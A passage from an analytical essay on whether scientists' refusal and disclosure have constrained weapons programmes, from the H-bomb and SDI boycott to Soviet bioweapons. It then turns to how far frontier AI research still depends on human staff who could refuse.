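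Bethe was not a neutral witness, since he was a friend of Oppenheimer's and had himself refused to work on the bomb, so a finding of delay would have reflected badly on him. His argument also assumes that the new design came from an insight that more staff could not have hastened. But more first-rate theorists might have exposed the flaws in the old design sooner, and one of them might have thought of the new one. Teller and Wheeler told the government in the summer of 1950 that theoretical analysis was a major bottleneck because of "the shortage of the right men". They were lobbying for more staff, but they were also describing the work as it stood, before anyone knew how it would turn out.

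A little over 13 months passed between Truman's decision and the first paper on the new design. Even if Bethe, Fermi and Feynman had all joined on the first day and found the design immediately, they could not have saved more time than that. Bethe missed only about the first five of those months. The refusals may plausibly have caused a delay of a few months, though no document shows one.

Teller's four years are much harder to believe. In *Observations on the Development of the H-Bomb*, a second account written in 1954, Bethe (1989) explained that besides people and an idea, the weapon required efficient atomic bombs to set it off and fast computers to design it. The laboratory didn't have good enough versions of either until about 1950 or 1951. Teller's own conduct also counts against his estimate. In 1947 he recommended putting off work on the hydrogen bomb for two years until computers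 improved, and he later estimated that he spent only about two months on it between 1947 and 1949.

### A second laboratory

The recruiting trouble may eventually have increased American capacity to build nuclear weapons. Wheeler, dismayed that so few theorists would go to New Mexico, decided to "take the work to the men" and set up a hydrogen bomb group at Princeton in 1951. Teller wanted a new laboratory, and in December 1951 he told the advisory committee that Los Alamos had become too rigid and that competent scientists would join a more flexible one. The commission opened the laboratory at Livermore, California, in July 1952.

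Livermore did nothing to speed up the first hydrogen bombs. Bethe pointed out that Los Alamos had already planned its next major test series, and quoted Bradbury as saying that Los Alamos had developed every successful thermonuclear weapon up to 1954. Livermore later became a full partner in designing the American arsenal. Refusal was only one reason for founding it, since Teller had also quarreled with Bradbury over test dates and who should direct the work. Still, a government that can't get enough people to join one organization can create another, which will go on making weapons after the original refusers change their minds.

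Opponents of the bomb did suffer professionally, though the harm was small compared with what Stalin's or Saddam's scientists risked. Conant lost an election for president of the National Academy of Sciences, and a chemist who supported the bomb told the FBI that he had helped defeat him. Truman did not reappoint Oppenheimer to the advisory committee in 1952, and in 1954 the commission revoked his security clearance after a hearing that examined his advice and his influence over other scientists, as well as his left-wing past. Bethe, who had openly refused to work on the bomb, kept his career and his access to secrets. The government apparently worried more about a senior adviser who might persuade others to stay away than about one theorist who refused to take part.

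### The boycott of Reagan's missile defense

In the 1980s far more scientists refused, and they did so together. In 1983 President Ronald Reagan proposed a shield against nuclear missiles, partly based in space. The Pentagon called it the Strategic Defense Initiative, but critics called it Star Wars. In the spring of 1985 the program's research office began aggressively recruiting academics, and soon described their response as "immediate and overwhelming". Physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois replied with a pledge neither to seek nor to accept money from the program.

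By May 1986 more than 6,500 people had signed the pledge, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*. About 3,700 were faculty members and 2,800 were graduate students. The signers included 57 percent of the faculty in the country's top 20 physics departments. The pledge bound each signer regardless of how many others joined.

The boycott does not seem to have left the program short of university researchers. A spokesman told the Los Angeles Times that academics sent the program office 3,000 unsolicited proposals early in 1986, and that it could fund only a tenth of them. Even if the boycott had halved the number of proposals, the office still had ten for every one it could fund. Universities also did only a small part of the program's work, and most of the money went to defense companies and government laboratories.

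The boycott could still have lowered the quality of the research if the best people had stayed away. The program's chief scientist, James Ionson, said that the vast majority of signers worked in fields unrelated to missile defense. His office had an interest in saying so, but the program did lose little when a particle theorist promised not to build lasers. Most signers also gave up no funding, because nine in ten applicants would not have received any. Lisbeth Gronlund, a Cornell graduate student who spoke for the campaign, conceded that plenty of people were still willing to do the work.

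Scientists in Britain got a similar result. AIP's *Hundreds of British scientists pledge to boycott SDI research* reports that 545 of the 1,051 scientists in at least 30 university departments signed the pledge. Britain had still received £25.7 million in SDI contracts by the autumn of 1986, including £8 million for government laboratories, whose staff the campaign had not reached.

The organizers hoped to have more effect in Congress than in the laboratories. John Kogut, one of their leaders, had collected nearly 7,000 signatures, including 21 from Nobel laureates. Kogut claimed in *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program* that the campaign had convinced many members of Congress that the program was a bad idea. Congress did cut Reagan's budget requests for the program, by about a quarter for 1986 and about a third for 1987. But it had cut the 1985 request by about a fifth before the pledge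 existed. Members were also worried about the deficit and a 1972 treaty that limited missile defenses. Despite the cuts, the program's budget more than doubled between 1985 and 1987.

If the boycott affected those votes, it did so as evidence of what experts thought. A legislator who couldn't judge the physics could see that most professors in the best departments would turn down money rather than take part. An ordinary petition would have been weaker evidence, because signing one requires no sacrifice. This effect doesn't depend on whether anyone can replace the refusers, but it requires a legislature that can say no to the executive.

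### The Göttingen declaration

On 12 April 1957, 18 leading West German nuclear scientists publicly refused to work on nuclear weapons. A week earlier, Chancellor Konrad Adenauer had described tactical nuclear weapons as little more than a further development of artillery, and his government wanted them for the new West German army. The scientists replied that each such weapon could do as much damage as the Hiroshima bomb, and that they would all refuse to take part in producing, testing or using atomic weapons in any way. They also said they wanted to keep developing peaceful nuclear energy, for which the government needed them.

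Six of the 18, including Heisenberg, Weizsäcker and Hahn, had been prisoners at Farm Hall. Historians still argue over whether these men held anything back from Hitler, because they explained themselves only after the war. This time they announced and signed their refusal in advance, so their intent is on record.

Adenauer was annoyed, but he invited several of them to talk and issued a conciliatory joint statement. He then won an absolute majority in that September's election. Despite the scientists' protest, parliament voted in March 1958 to equip the army with missiles and aircraft that could carry nuclear warheads, with the United States keeping control of the warheads.

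The physicists who signed the 1957 Göttingen declaration may have made a German bomb less likely. West Germany had promised its allies in 1954 not to produce nuclear weapons on its own territory, so there was no open program for the scientists to leave. But in 1957 and 1958 its defense minister was secretly discussing joint production with France and Italy. Any German share of that project would have needed nuclear physicists, and most of the obvious candidates had just refused to work on nuclear weapons. Charles de Gaulle ended the talks after taking power in France in 1958, before the project got far enough to test that refusal. American opposition would have been a serious obstacle even without the declaration.

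### Japan's universities and the defense ministry

Refusal in Japan lasted much longer, because institutions took it up. The Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's scientists, resolved in 1950 never to take part in research for war. It adopted a similar statement in 1967, after news broke that the US Army had helped pay for a physics conference in Japan. Most universities avoided military research for decades, but Japan still developed tanks, missiles and fighter aircraft. It is unclear how much the universities gave up, because the defense ministry offered them little money and relied on companies and its own laboratories.

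The defense ministry tested this refusal in 2015 by opening a grant program for basic research to outsiders. In March 2017 the council reaffirmed its two earlier statements. It criticized the program for giving the government too much influence over research, and asked universities to review military-related proposals on technical and ethical grounds. The ministry's figures show who applied:

| Year | Universities | Public research institutes | Companies |
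|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 58 | 22 | 29 |
| 2016 | 23 | 11 | 10 |
| 2017 | 22 | 27 | 55 |
| 2018 | 12 | 12 | 49 |

The steep drop in applications in 2016 can't be attributed to the council, which had not yet issued its statement. Applications from companies also fell even faster than those from universities. The 2017 figures are better evidence of the council's influence. The ministry raised the program's budget that year from 600 million yen to 11 billion, and company applications rose more than fivefold while university applications did not rise. In 2018 Hokkaido University gave up a grant for research on reducing the drag on ships, citing the council's position.

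The universities' refusal changed who did the research but probably didn't prevent much of it. Companies and public institutes took up the money that universities left. Some of their projects may have been worse, or less basic, than the universities' would have been, but the application figures don't measure that.

The refusal has since weakened considerably. In 2022 the council's president told the government that researchers could no longer simply separate technology with military uses from other technology, though the council said its 2017 position stood. Universities submitted 44 applications in 2024 and 123 in 2025, with the 2025 figure more than twice that of the program's first year. National universities had spent two decades under tight budgets, and the war in Ukraine and China's growing military power had made defense work more respectable. The government had also put pressure on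 the council. In 2020 the prime minister refused to appoint six of its nominees, and a 2025 law provided for turning it from a state body into a separate corporation in 2026.

### When refusal mattered

Refusal depended heavily on how threatened the refusers felt. Rotblat left when the German threat disappeared, and Bethe returned when war broke out in Korea. Bethe had told Bradbury in advance that he might return if war came, so his refusal was in effect conditional on peace. This is a serious weakness in refusal as a constraint, because a government usually wants a weapon most when its scientists are most afraid of the enemy.

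The number of people who refused mattered less than how many others could do the same work. Thousands refused to work on missile defense, but the program office still had far more applicants than it could fund. Only a handful of leading theorists refused to work on the hydrogen bomb, but they came closer to delaying it, because very few people could have found the flaw in the classical Super or thought of the alternative. They would have been more likely to delay it if the laboratory had been waiting for a calculation that only they could do.

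Refusers also had more political influence where the government hadn't yet committed itself. The Göttingen scientists spoke before West Germany had a bomb program, when they lost nothing by staying out and the government still wanted their help with reactors. American physicists had a similar opportunity in the three months before Truman's decision, but the debate was secret, and neither the public nor most of Congress could follow it. Bethe could argue his case in print only after the decision, when he was opposing a presidential order.

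Japanese universities kept up their refusal the longest, probably because individual scientists didn't have to decide alone. A researcher who wanted defense money had to get the proposal past a university committee, and one who didn't could point to a rule. This protects a refusal from individual changes of mind, like those that ended Bethe's and Fermi's refusals within a year. But it also gives a government fewer targets, since it can try to change one council or offer money to poor universities instead of persuading thousands of scientists.

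## Can secrecy stop workers from refusing?

Secrecy can keep most of a program's workers from refusing, but it works least well on the few who would be hard to replace. The physicists who refused to work on the hydrogen bomb knew what it was, and many knew colleagues who felt the same way. Compartmentalization, which gives workers only the information their own tasks require, can keep them from learning what they are building and who else objects.

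Isolation can keep doubters from finding allies even when doubts are common. Suppose one in ten people in a laboratory of 100 would rather not do the work. If they can all talk freely, each doubter has nine possible allies. If managers divide the laboratory into teams of five and forbid them to discuss their work with other teams, about two-thirds of the doubters (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66) will have no ally on their own team.

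### Workers who didn't know they were making a bomb

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project for the US Army, called compartmentalization "the very heart of security". *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a US government history from the National Counterintelligence Center, describes how the army applied it. Employees worked in small teams that could not inspect or discuss one another's work. Officials split up plant blueprints so that each person saw as little of the whole as possible. They also had suppliers make equipment in one place and assemble it in another. At the electromagnetic plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which enriched uranium, they gave workers a plausible but false explanation of the process and its product. Many people learned what they had been working on from radio reports about Hiroshima, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

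*How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) uses a once-secret personnel report to count about half a million workers over the whole war, some four times as many as at the project's peak. Among construction workers at Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, about a fifth left in an average month, and resignations outnumbered dismissals by three to one. The report lists the reasons for resigning, such as illness (26 percent), another job (14 percent), poor working conditions (13 percent) and wages (2 percent). The reasons add up to 100 percent, and none is an objection to making a bomb. A personnel clerk might not have recorded such an objection, but few of these workers knew enough to raise one.

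Their refusal probably wouldn't have done much damage anyway, because the contractors were already replacing thousands of workers a month and still got the plants built. Only a mass walkout would have stood out from the ordinary turnover.

A program can hide its purpose from operators more easily than from designers, because operators can follow instructions without knowing what the work is for. Someone at a control panel only needs to know which reading to keep steady and what to do when it drifts. A designer has to choose between alternatives, and can't choose well without knowing what the device is for. The problems designers have to solve also reveal the purpose. A physicist who has to calculate how quickly two pieces of uranium-235 must come together will know that the work isn't for a power plant.

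Los Alamos therefore had to tell its scientists far more. The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* recounts that Oppenheimer gave written information to anyone who could work better with it, and started a weekly colloquium. Groves complained that the speakers discussed too much of the overall project. They compromised by admitting scientists but not technicians. The laboratory had at most a couple of thousand people, so the army kept the secret from most of the project's workforce while sharing it with the people whose refusal could have hurt the project.

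### Scientists who knew about the bomb

Secrecy still made refusal less likely among those who knew they were making a bomb. Many had joined because they feared Germany would build one. Late in 1944 an American intelligence mission established that there was no chance of this, but the army didn't tell the Los Alamos scientists, according to *Thoughts on Making the Bomb* (Lamperti, 2012). They came to realize it anyway, but without an official announcement they had no obvious moment to ask whether to go on.

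Joseph Rotblat left that December. The authorities let him go on condition that he hide his real reason by saying he was leaving for his family, and that he have no further contact with his colleagues. Robert Wilson, who led the experimental physics division, later said that he would have liked to stop when Germany surrendered, but that stopping "was not in the air". He said he didn't know anyone who had stopped, though Rotblat had left five months before the surrender.

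Wilson might have stayed even if he had known that Rotblat had left. He wasn't entirely isolated, because he had organized discussions about the bomb's effect on civilization, and Oppenheimer had used them to persuade him that the work should continue after Germany's defeat. But Wilson regretted his choice for decades, and the army had kept him from learning about the one colleague who had left.

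Secrecy also let officials suppress protest without answering it. The Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) recounts that Szilard's petition against using the bomb on Japan without warning spread quickly at Oak Ridge until the military stopped it. The military called the petition a security risk because it implied that the project had a usable weapon. A written objection to a secret purpose has to reveal that purpose, so officials can treat almost any such petition as a leak. The museum adds that only a few people at each site knew enough about their work to consider signing.

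### The cost of keeping scientists apart

Szilard told Congress after the war that the United States could have had the bomb 18 months earlier without compartmentalization. He said the policy had kept the scientists from realizing they might produce enough uranium 235 for bombs, because the relevant facts "were in a different compartment". Groves believed the policy made the project more efficient by keeping people to their own jobs. Both men were defending positions they had held throughout the war, and nobody has verified Szilard's figure.

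There is better evidence that the secrecy rules hindered the work. Groves forbade Los Alamos to discuss production schedules and engineering details from the other sites, though the Department of Energy calls this information vital to the laboratory. The physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos after a month, partly because he found the security policy depressing and thought it made a very hard job harder. He objected to the conditions rather than the bomb, so the policy helped drive away a scientist who had been willing to work on it. James Franck, another physicist on the project, conceded in September 1945 that the army had to be unrelenting about secrecy, but said this had wasted talent and "precious time".

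Gaurav Kampani argues that secrecy among colleagues also hampered uranium enrichment in Iraq. He blames both Jafar's restrictions on information and Jafar's choice of technique. Specialists who can't share information are less likely to challenge such a choice. In the roundtable by McAllister and colleagues, Kampani adds that the outside bodies that would normally check a program's claims can't check a clandestine one, so political leaders have to judge technical work they don't understand. Iraq had other serious problems, so nobody can say how much of its delay came from secrecy.

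India is a clearer case because it had competent engineers and built a weapon. Kampani (2014), in *New Delhi's Long Nuclear Journey*, found that India couldn't deliver its weapons reliably until 1994–95, about five years after acquiring them. He blamed secrecy, which Indian leaders had imposed because they feared foreign pressure to give up the program. Officials passed on sensitive decisions by word of mouth, and sometimes wrote plans in pencil and destroyed them after a meeting. During a crisis with Pakistan in 1989–90, they still hadn't shown the prototype weapon to the air force that would have to drop it, according to *India's Nuclear Proliferation Policy*.

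India intended to deliver the weapon with the Mirage 2000, a French fighter flown by its air force. But Kampani (2014), in *Author’s Response to H-Diplo*, explained that nobody had asked the air force to evaluate the aircraft for nuclear missions or to master the computer code it would need to modify. The air force had needed about five years to rewrite the code of an older and simpler aircraft, so a late start on the Mirage was a serious setback.

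The historian Jayita Sarkar, in South Asian Voices' *Article Review*, objected that Kampani relied heavily on anonymous interviews, which other researchers can't easily check. She also thought that scarce resources and the sanctions after India's 1974 nuclear test could explain much of the delay. Kampani replied that the government had funded the program generously, and that technology controls hadn't stopped India from buying the Mirages. His reply is more convincing about the aircraft than about the program as a whole. Secrecy probably delayed the work by five years at most, since some of it would have taken time anyway.

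India's leaders were hiding the program from foreign governments and had no particular reason to fear that their scientists would refuse. But compartmentalization slows a program whatever the reason for it. In the simple delay model used earlier, rules that make all critical staff 15 percent less productive delay a project as much as a walkout by 30 percent of them, if managers can replace half the lost work. A government that compartmentalizes only to prevent refusal could easily lose more time than it would have lost to the refusals.

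### Disclosure and the Soviet biological weapons program

A scientist in a secret program who can't organize a walkout can still tell outsiders about the program. Disclosure takes only one person who knows enough, and hiring a replacement doesn't undo it. But its effect depends on who hears it and what they want. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, two scientists at Los Alamos, each gave the Soviet Union information about the design of the atomic bomb, without knowing that the other was doing the same. Their disclosures helped a second country build the weapon instead of restraining its development.

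The best case for disclosure as a restraint is the Soviet biological weapons program. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons. Over the next two years its leaders secretly expanded their program and created Biopreparat, an organization that officially developed vaccines and other products for medicine and industry. Biopreparat did some real civilian work, which made the cover more convincing. At its height it employed more than 30,000 people, according to *Biohazard* (1999), the memoir of Biopreparat's former deputy head, Ken Alibek.

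Biological weapons work suits this kind of cover because a fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon. A technician who ran one could believe the institute made medicines. Insiders called the cover stories "legends", and people with partial clearance might be told that the work was for defense against a foreign attack. These stories would not have fooled a scientist who was trying to make plague resistant to antibiotics or turn it into particles fine enough to lodge in the lungs.

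Senior scientists could still be wrong about why the country needed the weapons. Alibek wrote that he had believed the United States had a secret program of its own until he toured American facilities in December 1991 and saw no sign of one. He resigned soon afterward. Like the Los Alamos scientists who feared a German bomb, he knew what he was making but couldn't check whether the threat used to justify it was real.

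The first senior defector was Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad. In October 1989, on an official trip to France, he contacted the British embassy in Paris. He told British intelligence that the program was far larger than Western governments had thought and included work on antibiotic-resistant plague. The British and American governments kept his information from the public and raised it privately with Mikhail Gorbachev in 1990. Soviet officials denied having an offensive program, but in January 1991 they let British and American specialists visit four Biopreparat sites. Their hosts concealed much, and the visitors left convinced that Pasechnik had told the truth.

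The program did change, but it is hard to say how much of the change was because of Pasechnik. Alibek wrote that Gorbachev ordered Biopreparat to end its offensive work in 1990, but that Alibek's superior added wording to the order that preserved Biopreparat's capacity to produce weapons. In April 1992 Russian President Boris Yeltsin banned offensive work by decree, and that September Russia agreed with Britain and the United States on further visits. By then the Soviet Union had collapsed and Russia had little money for weapons research, so the program would probably have shrunk even if Pasechnik had never left.

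Alibek didn't leave for the United States until the autumn of 1992, so his defection can't have caused Yeltsin's ban. He told American officials much more about the program, including parts Pasechnik hadn't known about, though specialists have questioned some of his later claims. Even with this information, the West couldn't control what happened next. The visits stopped in the mid-1990s, and Russia never opened its main military biological laboratories to the foreign inspectors, so outsiders couldn't confirm that all the work had ended.

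Pasechnik probably had more effect by telling the British what he knew than he could have had by resigning quietly in Leningrad. Biopreparat could find another institute director, but it couldn't undo the disclosure. He had to leave the country first because no Soviet court, newspaper or legislature would have taken up his case. A state can make such disclosures harder by keeping its scientists at home, but this also cuts them off from foreign colleagues and equipment.

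An insider in a democracy may not have to go so far. But officials kept the Manhattan Project secret even from Congress, except for a few leaders who agreed to help pass its budget without explaining it. When Congressman Albert Engel demanded more information in February 1945, officials persuaded him to drop his objections to the funding by promising him a visit.

### What AI researchers can know about their work

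AI companies have begun to compartmentalize too, mainly to protect themselves from theft. OpenAI uses a system it calls "tenting", which limits information about a project to employees admitted to it. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), which summarizes a Financial Times report, lists code, data and conversations among the things OpenAI restricted. While OpenAI was developing o1, an early reasoning model, the people working on it could discuss it only with colleagues who had access to the project, according to The Decoder. OpenAI sped up its security changes after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025.

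OpenAI ran into the same difficulty as Groves. Teams found it harder to work together, and development slowed. One person said of the early rules that "you either had everything or nothing", but added that the company had since given more people access to the projects they needed to know about.

So far these barriers haven't kept employees from learning about unreleased models or talking about them. More than two dozen sources spoke to Axios for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). Many employees at the two companies doubted that their strongest internal models could be released safely, and some were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. If the companies do that, outside researchers will have no product to test, and the public will depend much more on what employees disclose. Tighter tenting would then matter more,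 because fewer people would have anything to disclose.

Military use raises a different problem, because companies train general-purpose models before anyone has decided what the models will be used for. Unlike a bomb designer, who has to know the purpose of the design, a researcher who makes a model better at analyzing images or writing code may not know whether the improvement will help a hospital or an air force. The company doesn't have to deceive the researcher, whose work is finished by the time the military adapts the model to a particular task.

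In July 2025 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting". The announcements gave few details. OpenAI agreed in February 2026 to put its models on classified networks, but The Intercept (2026) reported in March that neither the company nor the government would release the contract. The publication sued and obtained more than 400 pages of records, many heavily redacted. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), the government blacked out descriptions of work it had added to the contracts, as well as OpenAI's entire section on "System Oversight". OpenAI says its agreement bars the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. An employee who relies on that assurance can't easily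 check whether the military is keeping to it.

Even the head of a company may not know how the military uses its models. After an American airstrike killed 120 schoolchildren in Iran, Bloomberg News asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the military had used the company's tools in the attack. He said he didn't know. Groves knew what every part of the Manhattan Project was for and could have told the scientists, but Amodei couldn't have told his researchers whether the military had used their work in the attack.

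Some of the people closest to these uses know more. The February agreement provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military, including with combatant commands. They can see at least some of what the models do there, but they are few, and people who object to military work are unlikely to volunteer. The engineers are probably also easier to replace than the researchers who train the models, because they adapt a system that already works. At Los Alamos, by contrast, the people who were hardest to replace were also among the best informed.

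Google employees responded to this uncertainty by objecting before the work began. In April 2026 they asked the company to reject all classified work, because it couldn't monitor its models on networks cut off from the internet. Otherwise, they wrote in a letter quoted by The Next Web, harmful uses might occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them". One organizer called classified work "by definition opaque", according to Newswav's *Google employees urge CEO to reject 'inhumane' classified military AI use*. Since the employees couldn't tell harmless classified projects from harmful ones, they had to oppose both. It is harder for a company to accept that demand than a request to drop one named project, and the employees had to make it while the contract was still being negotiated.

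Secrecy about military uses does much less to prevent refusal by people who object to building very powerful AI at all. Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic over the race to superintelligence, didn't need to know which agency would use its next model. This objection depends on how capable the models are becoming, which a company can't easily hide from the people who train and test them. The company could still keep that information from the rest of its staff, who would then have less reason to join a refusal.

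## How much does frontier AI still depend on people who could refuse?

Each leading AI company probably still depends on a core of a few dozen to a few hundred people, but AI systems now do a growing share of the research. Evidence from late 2026 suggests that a laboratory that lost 15 percent of its human research labor would finish a two-year project about a month late. A much larger walkout could cause a far longer delay, and so could a small one by the people who choose what to try next.

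### What a frontier model needs

The scarcest input to a nuclear bomb program was usually uranium 235 or plutonium, and most of the Manhattan Project's workers built or ran the plants that made them. Frontier AI needs chips, electricity, data, money and people. Chips are the closest equivalent to those materials, because very few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells.

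Chips are more flexible than uranium, though, which weakens refusals aimed at a single project. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on Astra, then its newest model, after finding early signs that it might have critical cyberattack capabilities. The following week, the computing power that researchers used for one kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent. But they used more on other models, which offset about 85 percent of the drop, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on how AI is changing its research. If researchers refused to work on one model, the company could likewise move the idle chips to another.

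Refusal by an AI company's staff can only hold back the next improvement, because the company keeps the models they have already finished. If everyone left tomorrow, its owner or government could go on using its best model, including for research. The Manhattan Project was more vulnerable in 1943, when the army would have had no bomb if the physicists had left Los Alamos.

People still account for a large part of the cost of developing frontier AI. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated that research staff, including their equity, accounted for 29 to 49 percent of the cost of developing several leading models from 2020 to 2023. Douglas and Verstyuk's method uses an input's share of costs as its exponent in the delay model, so the exponent for labor would be between about 0.3 and 0.5. Spending on chips has grown enormously since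 then, so labor's share and exponent may now be lower.

### The critical staff and what companies pay for them

No company publishes a count of its critical staff, but the credits on technical reports give a rough idea. DeepSeek's January 2025 report on its R1 model names about 200 people, 18 of them as core contributors. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 names more than 3,000, who must include many people the company could replace fairly easily. If each of five or six leading companies has a core of a few dozen to a few hundred people, the world total is probably under 2,000. That is a guess, but it would have to be far too low for the group to be as large as the workforce of a bomb program. More than 1,200 AI company employees signed the July 2026 statement calling for help with a slowdown, though nobody knows how many of them were critical staff.

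Companies have paid very large sums for such people. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Such offers suggest that a few researchers are very hard to replace, but pay is an imperfect measure of how hard. A researcher who makes a $10 billion computing budget 1 percent more productive is worth $100 million to the company, even if several other people could have done the same. The company may also be paying to weaken a rival.

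OpenAI's experience is a rough test of how much losing senior staff hurts an AI company. In 2024 it lost its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, and its chief research officer, Bob McGrew. Meta hired away several more of its researchers in the summer of 2025. OpenAI still released o1 in September 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025. Most of the work on both models may have been finished before people left, and both might have come sooner if everyone had stayed. Still, OpenAI kept producing leading models despite losing several people whom an outsider would have called indispensable. These departures were not refusals, however, and Sutskever and Murati each founded another AI company, so their skills remained in the field.

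### What slows replacement, and what speeds it up

Critical staff have some tacit knowledge, which they learned by doing the work and can't easily write down. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that bomb design depends so heavily on tacit knowledge that a country could partly lose the ability to design bombs if its designers stopped passing that knowledge on.

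Engineers gain the same kind of knowledge from large training runs. While training Llama 3, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, mostly from faulty hardware. An engineer who has worked on a run like that will recognize trouble that a newcomer with the same degree would miss. Few people have this experience, because few companies can afford such runs.

Published research makes it faster to replace workers who refuse. OpenAI kept the method behind o1 secret, but DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model, four months later. DeepSeek published its method and the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. A new team can build on a model like R1 instead of starting from scratch. Researchers also change employers often and take what they know with them.

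AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, may also be reducing how much tacit knowledge a company loses when an engineer leaves. OpenAI says in its September report that its agents are very good at troubleshooting the company's research systems. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Posts to a main internal channel for technical help also declined.

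### How much of the research AI does

The most detailed evidence comes from OpenAI. In August 2026 its research organization ran 3.1 workdays of agent labor for every workday of human labor, counting eight hours as a day. By October, average agent use had reached 5.7 workdays per researcher, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Agents accounted for about 85 percent of the hours worked. But an hour of an agent's work can be worth much less than an hour of a good researcher's, because agents may produce work that someone later throws away. Some researchers OpenAI interviewed complained of "AI slop".

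Success rates are more informative. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier" and published in November, estimated how often agents finished the tasks that researchers gave them without any human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results:

| Task | Earlier success rate | Latest success rate |
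|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | | 79% (August–October) |
| Writing code to run and serve models | | 25% (August–October) |

OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so the increase does not measure improvement in the agents alone. The rates also cover only delegated tasks, and agents would presumably do worse on the tasks researchers kept.

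The high rate for monitoring matters for refusal because monitoring a training run takes the kind of experience that makes an engineer hard to replace. People still choose the direction of research. In the September report, they set priorities and decided which results to pursue, while high-level planning made up a minimal part of what agents produced. The researchers interviewed for the November report credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

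Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* measures the same change differently, with an index of how much of the company's AI research its model Claude performs. Staff drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and grouped them into categories. Claude then investigated how each was done, and a separate copy of Claude rated it on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy, as the Chinese outlet IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes. In August 2026 Claude led 26 percent of the work, up from less than 1 percent in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90 percent. Leading meant completing most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. Claude did none of the work with full autonomy. Because Anthropic used its own model as the judge, the ratings may overstate Claude's role, but even they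 show a person involved in all of the work.

### Can AI choose the right experiments?

If AI agents can write code but can't decide what to test, a laboratory will still need its best researchers. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested part of this ability, which they call experimental taste. They wrote eight research problems on subjects such as selecting training data and fine-tuning a model. In each run, a person or an AI model proposed experiments and interpreted the results. The same AI coding agent always did the programming, to separate judgment from coding skill. Each person or model had up to 40 hours of computing on one H100, a powerful Nvidia chip.

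Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt on each as the standard. They compared how much computing time a model and the expert needed to reach the same score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best, at 2.3 times the experts' efficiency (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert. The efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

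The problems were easier to score than most real research because each came with a quick, reliable measure of success, and none required choosing a problem worth solving. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half, though with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. They also noticed that models were worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from random variation. The quality of the models' final results doubled only about every 15 months, much more slowly than their efficiency.

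Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a truly new component. None of the human experts' submissions had one either. Of these, 92 percent used existing methods or combinations of them, and the rest modified an existing method. The test therefore can't show whether people still have to supply new ideas or whether the best researchers are still better at inventing things. It shows only that 40 hours on one chip gave neither people nor models much chance to invent anything.

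An AI's ability to choose research problems is harder to test, partly because good researchers disagree about which to choose. Anthropic built a separate benchmark from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and estimated that experienced researchers would agree with the benchmark's answers only 77 percent of the time. If research leaders refused to work and a company replaced them with AI, it might not find out for months whether the AI was choosing badly. Until then, the company would see no harm from the refusals.

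### Labor or computing power?

Replacing people with AI agents will make much difference only if more research labor speeds up progress. If progress depends almost entirely on how many experiments the available chips can run, neither a walkout nor a large supply of AI labor will change its pace much.

Whitfill and Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to settle this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, but their result depended on what they assumed counts as an experiment. In their basic model, labor and computing power substituted for each other easily. When they accounted for the growing size of the experiments that frontier research requires, the same data showed that the two were strong complements.

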